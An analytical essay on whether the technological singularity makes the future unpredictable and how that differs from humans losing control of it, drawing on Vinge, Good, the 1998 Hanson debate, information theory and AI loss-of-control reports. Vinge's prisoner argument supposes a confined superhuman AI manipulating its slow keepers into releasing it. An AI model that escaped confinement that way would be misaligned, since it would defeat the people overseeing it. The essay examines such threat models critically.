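# Whether Rapid Technological Change Makes the Future Unpredictable, and How That Differs from Losing Control of It

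## What unpredictable means, and what out of human hands means

The technological singularity is a proposed future period of very rapid change, driven by intelligence greater than human. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 essay. Reference works commonly define it as a time when technological growth becomes uncontrollable and its consequences for civilisation unforeseeable. This definition combines the claim that nobody will be able to forecast what happens with the claim that no human will be able to steer it. Neither claim follows from the other without further argument. For example, sailors can forecast tides that they cannot alter, and a general can have full command of an attack whose direction the enemy cannot guess.

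Writers often conflate these claims. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Sandberg listed nine meanings of "technological singularity". One of them, the "prediction horizon", is the claim that rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge. The other eight concern such things as accelerating growth, machines that improve themselves, or a shift to new forms of organisation, and a reader could accept most of them and still think the result fairly easy to forecast. No item on the list is named loss of control. Sandberg objected that authors conflate elements that probably, but not necessarily, occur in parallel.

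Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes both claims. It defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", and it adds that matters will be "out of human hands" once superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than the best human minds) exists. To explain how anyone can call for urgent action about something unforeseeable, it offers the analogy of a terrorist who has wired a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay. Although nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, it is clear that the explosion will be devastating. The analogy explains how the call for action can make sense, but it weakens the definition, because an event with predictably devastating results is not unforeseeable in every respect.

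### Prediction comes in degrees

Anyone who considers some outcomes more likely than others is making a prediction, even if they aren't certain. A weather forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain, for example, is useful. Here, "unpredictable" means that no one can use the available evidence to rate some outcomes as clearly more likely than others.

Information theory provides a measure for the cases in between. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the result is in bits. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can give. Odds of 70 to 30 give 0.88 bits, 90 to 10 give 0.47, and 99 to 1 give 0.08. The forecast of rain, at 70 to 30, therefore removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty, but it is still a good reason to carry an umbrella.

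How much anyone can predict also depends on how finely they describe the outcome. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of dying this year. The insurer has almost no idea which customers will die, but it can say with great confidence that between 900 and 1,100 of them will. Similarly, the time of the bomb's explosion is unpredictable, but its effect is predictable. Transpolitica adds that one can be confident the explosion would provoke anguished discussion on social media, but not at all confident about what legislators would do. So the statement that the future will be unpredictable is incomplete without the feature of the future in question and the precision required.

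Finally, predictability depends on evidence, which differs from person to person. Players can't predict a face-down card, but a dealer who has looked at it knows what it is.

### Why forecasts fail

Often the forecaster lacks data because nobody has collected facts that already exist, as when an election has no polls. Collecting them improves the forecast, usually in proportion to the effort.

In chaotic systems the effort pays much worse. A system is chaotic when small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described something close to this in 1873, in an essay that Transpolitica quotes: a rock balanced on a mountainside, or a spark in a forest, may be too small a matter for any finite observer to take into account and may still decide something large. The modern treatment gives the limit a formula. Let δ be the error with which a forecaster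 measures the present state. After a time t the error has grown, on average, to δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of exponential growth. Let Δ be the largest error that the user of the forecast can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The horizon grows only logarithmically as measurements improve. If the forecaster halves δ, the horizon becomes (1/λ) ln(2Δ/δ), which is the old horizon plus ln 2/λ. Each halving adds the same amount, however accurate the instruments already were. Suppose errors double every two days and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one. The horizon is then about 20 days, and halving the initial error adds two days. To reach 40 days, the forecaster needs instruments a thousand times more accurate than the original ones.

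Touchette and Lloyd measure the same growth in bits. In the simple chaotic equation they study, an interval of possible starting values widens on average by a factor of 2^λ at each step, with λ now measured in bits, so the forecaster loses λ bits of accuracy per step. The formula uses an average rate and holds only while the error is small compared with the whole range of the system. It also applies only to predicting the system's exact state. Past the horizon, a forecaster can still use long-run frequencies. For example, someone who has no idea whether it will rain on a given day next March may know very well how often it rains in March.

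Some forecasts depend on knowledge that nobody has yet discovered. Better data about the present does not help these forecasts in the same way, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. This argument applies to the content of the discovery. Whether it also rules out forecasts of a technology's cost or performance has to be settled by looking at records.

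The forecasting problem most closely tied to the singularity is predicting a mind more capable than one's own. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent would play just as well as that opponent. This argument is about the mind's choices, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether the results of those choices are also hard to predict.

### Control is relative to an agent and a set of actions

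Control is an agent's power to change an outcome in the direction the agent intends by choosing among the available actions. A claim about control means little until someone specifies the agent, the actions and the outcome. People have lost control when no choice open to them would much change the outcome in the direction they intend. Including another action, or more people who can act together, may change whether a situation counts as loss of control.

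This definition is close to the one in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes cases like wishing for the sun to rise, where a person gets the wish every morning without controlling anything. The paper also includes the setting of goals, which the definition above takes as given. By its definition, a group that can no longer agree on what it wants has lost some control even if its tools work perfectly.

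Chin and colleagues distinguish control over AI systems from control over what people care about, such as the food supply, two things that discussions of AI tend to blur. In their example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. Similarly, people could lose control of the food supply through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of it, and they might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. Any claim about control therefore has to specify who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues also report the objection that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. The objection has some force against the word "loss", but it leaves open whether people's choices now affect the outcome.

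Official definitions are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits loss of control to cases in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system and people could recover control only at extreme cost or not at all, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). For the second condition, the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI focuses on the model itself and describes the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries for a common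 definition clear enough to act on, and did not find one.

Unlike the general definition, the 2026 one does not define "control", and it covers only control of AI systems, so an economy or a treaty system that nobody could redirect would not count. It also includes cases in which recovery is possible at extreme cost. In those cases somebody still has an option that would change the outcome, though a terrible one, so under the general definition control has not been completely lost. None of the official definitions mentions prediction, so an AI system could meet every condition in them and still behave in a way that everyone had foreseen.

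### One official, two policies

A small example shows how a future can have one of these properties without the other. An official will choose policy A or policy B, and the result will be good or bad. The official wants the good result, and nobody else has a choice to make.

In case (a), a good result has a 99% chance under policy A and a 1% chance under policy B. Observers think the official is equally likely to choose either policy, so they give a good result a 50% chance (half of 99% plus half of 1%). They cannot predict the result at all, even though the official has almost complete control over it.

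In case (b), a good result has a 1% chance under either policy. Observers still cannot guess which policy the official will choose, but they can predict a bad result with 99% confidence anyway, and the official can do nothing to improve the odds.

In case (c), the chance is 50% under either policy, so the result is unpredictable and the official has no control over it. The common definition of the singularity describes this combination.

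In case (d) the chances are the same as in case (a), but observers know that the official will choose A. They can predict a good result, and the official controls it.

| Case | Good result under A | Good result under B | Observers' view of the choice | Uncertainty about the result | Information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 99% | 1% | A or B equally likely | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
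| (b) | 1% | 1% | A or B equally likely | 0.08 bits | 0 |
| (c) | 50% | 50% | A or B equally likely | 1 bit | 0 |
| (d) | 99% | 1% | certainly A | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The fifth column is the entropy of the result. The last column draws on communication theory. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, treats a controller as the sender on a communication channel, with the choice as the input and the final state as the output. The degree of control is then the mutual information between choice and result, meaning the amount by which learning the choice reduces uncertainty about the result. In case (a), learning the choice reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, so the degree of control is 0.92 bits. In cases (b) and (c), learning the choice does not reduce the uncertainty, so the figure is 0. Touchette and Lloyd call the remaining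 uncertainty, 0.08 bits in case (a), the "control loss". Their term refers to imprecise steering and has little to do with loss of control in the sense of the AI reports.

In case (d), observers already know the choice, so learning it tells them nothing, and the mutual information computed from their actual beliefs is 0. Yet the official still seems to have control, because the official could pick B and wreck the result. The usual repair is to take the largest mutual information that any pattern of choosing would give, which engineers call the capacity of the channel. When applied to an agent's actions and what the agent can later observe, this quantity is called empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) introduces. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states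 at will has log₂ N bits. With two results the maximum is 1 bit, and the official in cases (a) and (d) has 0.92 bits.

The maximum describes what the official could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) says that, in its own version, the maximising policy is a device for scoring the situation, "not a model of what the human will do". *Active Inference* (2026) instead holds that once an agent selects actions by pursuing an objective, its range of available choices shrinks, and so does its empowerment. On that view, an official who strongly prefers good results has less empowerment than an indifferent one. This may suit the study of how artificial agents explore, but it fits badly with the ordinary idea of control, in which the best position is to have a firm aim and the means to reach it.

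### Forecasts of what will happen if

The bits don't measure whether the agent can steer the result in the direction it intends. If the official in case (a) knows that one policy gives a 99% chance of a good result and the other 1%, but not which is which, the chance of success is 50% whichever the official picks. The channel from choice to result still has its 0.92 bits, but the official cannot use them. If the official mistakes each policy for the other, a bad result follows 99 times in 100. *Active Inference* distinguishes objective empowerment, the control that an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control that the agent believes it has.

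In this variant, the official lacks a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a given action. An unconditional forecast is a forecast of what will in fact happen. In case (a), the observers have excellent conditional forecasts (99% if A, 1% if B) but a worthless unconditional one, and the official needs only the conditional ones. Someone who knows nothing about the consequences of any available action has no control, however much those actions could physically change.

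Touchette and Lloyd prove a related formal result in their *Limits* paper. Their simplest case is a switch in position 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it or flip it. A controller that cannot see the switch cannot reduce uncertainty about its final position, because flipping an unknown position gives another unknown position. With one bit of information, the current position, the controller can set the switch exactly. The general theorem is that each bit the controller gathers about a system can add at most one bit to the reduction in uncertainty that blind action could achieve. Blind action is sometimes enough, because some actions bring many starting states to the same end. Pulling a hand brake is one such action, though the driver still has to know that it will stop the car.

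These forecasts can be very short. Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to the chaotic equation mentioned above, using Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method of control by small, well-timed nudges. If every action available to a controller stretches small differences, then without measurements it cannot hold the state in place and only adds another disturbance. If measurements deliver at least as many bits per step as the smallest λ among those actions, the controller can keep the state near a target indefinitely, even though nobody could forecast the uncontrolled system beyond a limited number of steps. So people may still be able to steer a distant future that nobody can foresee, provided they notice errors in time and can still correct them, as governments eventually did with leaded petrol.

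Control requires conditional forecasts, but people can lose control of something and still know exactly what it will do. Astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead and cannot change when they happen. Losing control may even make forecasting easier. Between case (a) and case (b), the official loses all influence, and the observers' uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.08 because they no longer have to guess what the official will do. Warnings about AI are often forecasts, right or wrong, about a world out of human hands. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* predicts that where regaining control is impossible, the resulting state will be locked in indefinitely and will probably be worse than people would have wanted.

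## Vinge's 1993 claim that superhuman intelligence ends prediction

The idea is older than Vinge's essay. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to the late computer pioneer John von Neumann, in which he recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, history appeared to be approaching some essential singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark is about how different life will become. Ulam doesn't mention intelligent machines there, or say whether anyone could foresee or choose the new way of life.

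In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and that one a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thus left open whether people could control the machine, but in that passage he did not claim that the outcome was unpredictable. He also predicted that someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

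Vinge came to the question of prediction through fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what known science might lead to, and Vinge found that superhuman intelligence made this difficult. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* quotes his early remark that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, "so that the world remains intelligible". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that such writers now felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now reached it in the near future.

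The difficulty was real, but novelists have to describe the future in more detail than forecasters do, down to characters, motives and conversations. Someone who couldn't write one convincing scene set in 2100 might still have good reasons to think some broad outcomes more likely than others.

### The argument of the essay

Vinge starts from the claim that technology will soon produce intelligence greater than human. He lists four ways this could happen: a computer "wakes up", a large network and its users "wake up" together, people become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists improve the brain itself. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons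 might compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He then argues that progress will speed up. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines will run such trials faster still, and they can work on making more intelligent machines. Vinge infers that the resulting era will be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

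Vinge draws conclusions from this about both control and prediction. The change will be an exponential runaway "beyond any hope of control", and a point where "our models must be discarded". When it comes, it may be a greater unknown than ever. He gives no argument linking the two conclusions. His comparison with animals makes this gap easy to miss, because animals neither understand people nor control them. He applies the comparison to control when he says that Good's machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He applies it to prediction when he asks what will happen a month or two after the event and offers only an analogy, the rise of humankind.

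Vinge gives separate arguments about control. He says governments could not stop the work even if they were all terrified of it, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also argues that people could not safely lock a superhuman mind away and use its answers. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thinking time in about 32 of the masters' seconds, and after a few such years would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to release. Building strict rules into the mind would also fail, in Vinge's view, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them.

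These arguments are themselves forecasts. The argument about bans concerns the period before the event, when ordinary models still apply. The argument about the prisoner concerns the behaviour of a superhuman mind, and it assumes that such a mind would want to escape and would succeed. If people had to discard all their models, they would have to discard this argument too.

Vinge might answer that his prisoner is only a fast thinker. He calls a human-like mind that runs at high speed "weak superhumanity", and distinguishes it from "strong superhumanity", which differs in the kind of thinking. A dog's mind running at very high speed would probably not arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of its own time. Vinge's claim about prediction depends mostly on the strong kind. Yet *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version of the essay published in *Whole Earth Review*,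 describes this kind too, at some length. Vinge says that strongly superhuman minds will communicate at rates far above speech, and will copy and merge pieces of themselves. He concludes that the era will be too different to fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging selves. This description is fairly specific for a period that he claims we cannot predict, though a reader may doubt all of it.

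### Setting the initial conditions

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the Singularity or confine its products, but he adds a qualification that later summaries often leave out. Because people are the initiators, he argues, they are free to set the initial conditions and make things happen in ways that are "less inimical than others". He compares this to an avalanche, since small things trigger even the largest one, and cautions that in both cases "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

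The phrase "beyond any hope of control" therefore seems to apply only once the runaway has begun. Before that, Vinge thinks people can change the outcome, but he doubts whether they have the conditional forecasts they would need to do so deliberately. They are like the official who can choose between two policies with opposite results but doesn't know which policy leads to which result.

Transpolitica finds a parallel in Maxwell, who wrote that when someone stands on a watershed, an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys they will descend into, which makes prediction impossible. Transpolitica concludes that people must act before the singularity passes beyond human influence. Whether acting early helps depends on what they know. In Maxwell's example, a spectator cannot predict the descent because they cannot detect the deviation, but a walker who chooses which way to step and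 knows what is in each valley can predict where the step will lead. If the walker doesn't know what is in either valley, acting early gives them no advantage, except perhaps time to find out.

### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine it critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a group that favored using technology to overcome human limits. Most people with whom Vinge had discussed the idea doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but the commenters largely accepted that it was possible. Vinge noted in his reply that they most often criticized his claim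 that superhumans would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that "the singularity" had come to mean at least three different things: verticality (extremely rapid technological progress), superintelligence (the creation of minds beyond the human level), and unpredictability (the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of his definition. If the first two came true and people still made decent forecasts, either there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but he wanted it settled so that people would stop talking past one another.

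His main argument was about Unpredictability, which taken literally means that nothing can be known about the later world. Anyone convinced of that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate what any present action would lead to. People can control an outcome without predicting what will happen, but they need conditional forecasts of what would follow from each action, and literal Unpredictability rules those out too. The argument does not prove that Unpredictability is false, since the future might really be unknowable, but it does show that Vinge cannot hold the literal version and also recommend setting good initial conditions. In his reply, Vinge wrote that if the transition is slow, speculation about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

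Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, he thought, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And if the builders gave a superintelligence the values they intended, those values would largely determine what the world became. Nobody can check these claims yet, and each depends on an assumption that a critic could reject. But they are reasons to think some outcomes more likely than others, and if literal Unpredictability were true, there could be no such reasons. Bostrom added that people might foresee the outline of such a world and still be unable to imagine what living in it would feel like.

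#### Goldfish and fog

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that minds don't fall on a single scale where each is baffled by those above it. He argued that understanding other minds depends on whether a mind can grasp abstract ideas at all and how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish fail because they apparently cannot abstract anything, but people have general language and have learned a good deal about possible minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Groups of people also understand and manage systems that no single member could. Hanson therefore thought that our view of the future fades gradually into many possibilities, as it always has, rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

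Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would be unpredictable, because people can often follow an explanation of something they could never have guessed. A student may need only an afternoon to understand a proof that mathematicians took a century to find. The argument suggests that people could understand a superhuman discovery once someone explained it, but forecasters need to know something about it beforehand.

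In the email discussion, the programmer Hal Finney gave a reply that holds even if the comparison with small animals is fair. A butterfly presumably understands nothing, but its instincts contain a sort of model of the world, in which large moving animals are threats to avoid. Butterflies cannot foresee most of what people do, but this model gets the part that matters to them right often enough for them to survive. People might likewise draw a few simple and correct conclusions about minds far beyond them. Finney's example also separates prediction from control, since a butterfly that correctly expects a net still cannot stop people from draining the meadow.

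#### Nielsen's separate hypotheses

The physicist Michael Nielsen came closest to separating the two claims. His Dominant AI Hypothesis is that within a few decades AI systems will take over every area of life on Earth in which human superiority has been important. His Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that if this happens, nobody will be able to make predictions beyond that point. The first is mainly about control and the second is about prediction, and Nielsen thought Vinge's argument needed both.

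Nielsen considered Dominant AI highly questionable. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. He also argued that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches, and that superintelligent machines might likewise want things that people don't compete for. Vinge replied that he liked the bacteria comparison, but worried that even if the best machines preferred to live elsewhere, second- and third-rate superhumans might stay in human territory.

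Nielsen was thinking of forecasts like those made before the 1996 American presidential election, when the evidence strongly favoured Bill Clinton over Bob Dole but did not make Clinton's victory certain. He found it ridiculous to suppose that nobody could make such forecasts about a world with dominant AI.

Nielsen recommended starting with what such an AI could not do. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one back in time, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, which suggests that people can find more such limits before any superintelligence exists. Computer science has limits too. One of Nielsen's examples is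 Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a huge logic circuit from a very short description of it. A computer can solve it in principle, but the time and space required become impractical even for modest descriptions.

This evidence rules out some futures with more confidence than is justified for most social forecasts, but hardly anyone is worried about those futures. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting. He also wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is already hard to forecast in the existing world. His examples refute the claim that nothing is predictable, but they leave open whether people could predict what they would most want to know.

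#### What the claim does to people who believe it

Sandberg complained that many conversations end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as some believers end theirs by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also encouraged people to feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as all-powerful and inevitable. Hanson quoted the complaint, said that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people who tried to analyse the post-singularity world, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

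A claim's bad effects do not show that it is false. But Sandberg had noticed people treating a claim about prediction as if it were also a claim about control, concluding that they were helpless because the future was unpredictable. If they then stopped looking for conditional forecasts, they would have less control than they could have had, whether or not the original claim was true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist and later one of the best-known people warning about danger from AI, defended something close to Vinge's strong claim. He wrote that when people imagine life after the Singularity, they keep their ordinary assumptions and change a few details. But those assumptions summarize how things have gone so far, and he argued that they come from evolution, the familiar behaviour of matter on a large scale, and the strategic situation of mortal beings, none of which would survive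 superintelligence. As a test, he proposed that anyone making an argument about the world after the Singularity should be able to program it into an AI that starts with no assumptions.

The test is useful, and it does not support total unpredictability. An argument that machines will want revenge fails it, because revenge is a habit of evolved animals. Nielsen's argument about copying quantum states probably passes. Yudkowsky rejected the question of what life would be like after the Singularity, but in the same comment he predicted that it would be rapid and complete, that human civilisation would not survive it, and that it would be a good thing. He expected it to be good because he thought more intelligent beings would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. At the time, he also thought it was a mistake to try to control an AI by giving it fixed goals.

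### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Vinge opened his reply by summarizing his position in two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for some more years. The second is that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He called this the mild form of his claim and found it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, though, he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on conclusions from an enormous amount of unconscious processing. To an observer, such a mind might look a lot like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

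Vinge also denied having meant that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it can mark a point at which a simple model stops working and a more complicated description has to replace it. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* repeats that a mathematical singularity involves some loss of regularity, but not necessarily infinity. This is a large retreat from his 1993 claim that models would have to be discarded and a new reality would rule. If a more complicated description can replace the simple one, forecasting becomes harder but remains possible.

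In an email of 7 September titled *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that the narrower wording, "qualitatively less understandable", was hard to object to. He then moved the argument to timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that in a billion years their descendants might create superhuman AI and a world that is now very hard to imagine. He understood Vinge to be suggesting that such a world would arrive within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and that those machines were only decades away.

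Hanson thought Vinge expected such speed because of his comparison with natural selection, which Hanson read as implying that progress gets faster when processors do. He objected that over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress sped up enormously although human brains ran no faster. Over the last century, he added, the rate of progress hardly changed although computers became vastly faster. Finney replied on the list that computers might still have been too small a share of total thinking power to matter, and that their effect might appear only after some threshold. That would explain Hanson's second observation, but it leaves open where the threshold is and how sharply progress would accelerate beyond it.

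In *Singularity*, an email of 16 September, Vinge (1998) restated his two points and added that they left the form of the later world "not at all specified or restricted". He ranked some ways the transition might go. A very fast takeoff, starting from many small connected devices, seemed most probable to him. The next most probable outcome was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. Gradual amplification of human intelligence tied for third with the slow merging of humanity and its machines into a sort of superorganism. He said betting was foolish, and his ranking covers the approach to the new world more than the world itself, but he was still telling people which futures he thought were more likely.

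Hanson gave up the same day. He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to defend, but that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. This was a little unfair, since "less understandable" describes how well people could forecast as well as the size of the change. But the narrow claim does have a defect. Almost any future would fit it, because Vinge named no quantity that people forecast now and would forecast worse later, and didn't specify how much worse their forecasts would get.

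In one of the last messages of the discussion, Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the singularity as a horizon, which moves as the observer moves. He still preferred the word "singularity", partly because the change would be so great that it was doubtful whether the same person would emerge from it. His concession implies that unpredictability depends on the observer, since a future can be opaque to unaltered people and fairly clear to the minds producing it. If those minds also control events, unaltered people can neither foresee what happens nor control it. That is probably the best argument for treating unpredictability and loss of control as one claim, but it depends on who holds power as well as on who understands what.

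### Three schools whose strong claims conflict

The strong claim persisted after Vinge retreated from it. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Yudkowsky divided writers on the Singularity into three schools and gave a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
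|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates coming change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
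| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that improve minds form a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence appears | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Extending today's curve of computer power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, produces a prediction that the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because once machines improved themselves at electronic speed, progress would no longer follow the curve that human engineers had set. The strong Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon claims also conflict with each other, because predicting that intelligence will surge until it reaches superintelligence means predicting what happens after the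 first superhuman mind.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains something from each school. He used the hardware curve to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, Good's feedback loop to explain how fast the change would be, and the limit on prediction to describe what would come after. These ideas are consistent as long as the curve is used only to predict events before superhuman intelligence, which is how Vinge used it. A writer who uses a curve to predict the world decades after superintelligence, and then answers critics by saying that nobody can know, contradicts himself.

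Yudkowsky supports the strong horizon claim with the familiar argument that people can't predict the moves of a stronger chess player, here the computer Deep Blue. This argument applies to a mind's choices but not to their results. None of his three schools has loss of control as its thesis. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. He includes neither control nor prediction in the definition.

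A modest but useful part of the original claim survives. Forecasts made by imagining what a person would do in the machine's place lose most of their basis, and many ordinary forecasts about politics and society are made this way. Forecasts based on physical limits, competition or a known aim keep some of theirs, though they will usually be coarse. Vinge came to accept work of this second kind. Hanson later published an essay predicting an economic upheaval more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and Vinge credited it with "spectacular insights", though he noted that some weirdness leaked in towards the end.

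The claim about control has to be judged separately, because people could understand a superintelligence perfectly and still be under its control. Two objections bear on this claim. Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would be dominant, and the philosopher Max More argued that it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations before it could change very much. Neither objection requires showing that anyone could predict what the machine would do.

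### Vinge's window in late 2026

In October 2026, a little over four years of Vinge's window remain. In the abstract of his essay, he set an earlier deadline, predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. The window is the more careful statement, and Vinge gave it because enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades. But he said only what would surprise him and gave no probability.

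Vinge also gave no test for whether superhuman intelligence had arrived. His four ways of reaching it include computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, and people whose computers make them superhumanly intelligent. Observers could argue for a long time over whether either had happened. His 1998 list of scenarios allows for a Singularity that nobody can recognise. A program that beats every human at one task doesn't settle the question, because Vinge was writing about general intelligence and the runaway progress that follows from it.

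Vinge named some signs to watch for. In 1993 he wrote that if the Singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off early in the next century, because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but mainly because of heat, and total computing power kept growing as manufacturers ran more processors in parallel. In his 1998 reply he added that if programmers kept writing deterministic software for the most powerful machines, he would bet against the Singularity, and that "non-deterministic, biological approaches" would be a strong sign in its favour. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing out their rules, and which usually choose each output partly by chance. On this point the evidence matches what Vinge said to expect if the Singularity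 were coming, but it doesn't show when it would arrive.

Other symptoms would take longer to confirm. One was persistent technological unemployment, which economists can distinguish from jobs moving to new sectors only after tracking displaced workers for years. Another was that the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. Vinge expected the event itself to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it, and to transform the world within months or days. If he was right about that, an uneventful October 2026 would be little evidence about what happens before the end of 2030.

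## Chess engines: known result, unknown moves

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Writers on AI still use Deep Blue to explain what people can and cannot foresee about a mind more capable than their own. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player would play just as well, so nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, applies this to Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up predicting its exact moves in order to build a machine that played better than any human.

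The principle covers only games too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who knows the game already plays perfectly, so no machine can outplay the child. The principle also covers only people who predict without a machine's help. A reader of the entry objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is right in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. That person would be running the program very slowly rather than predicting its moves.

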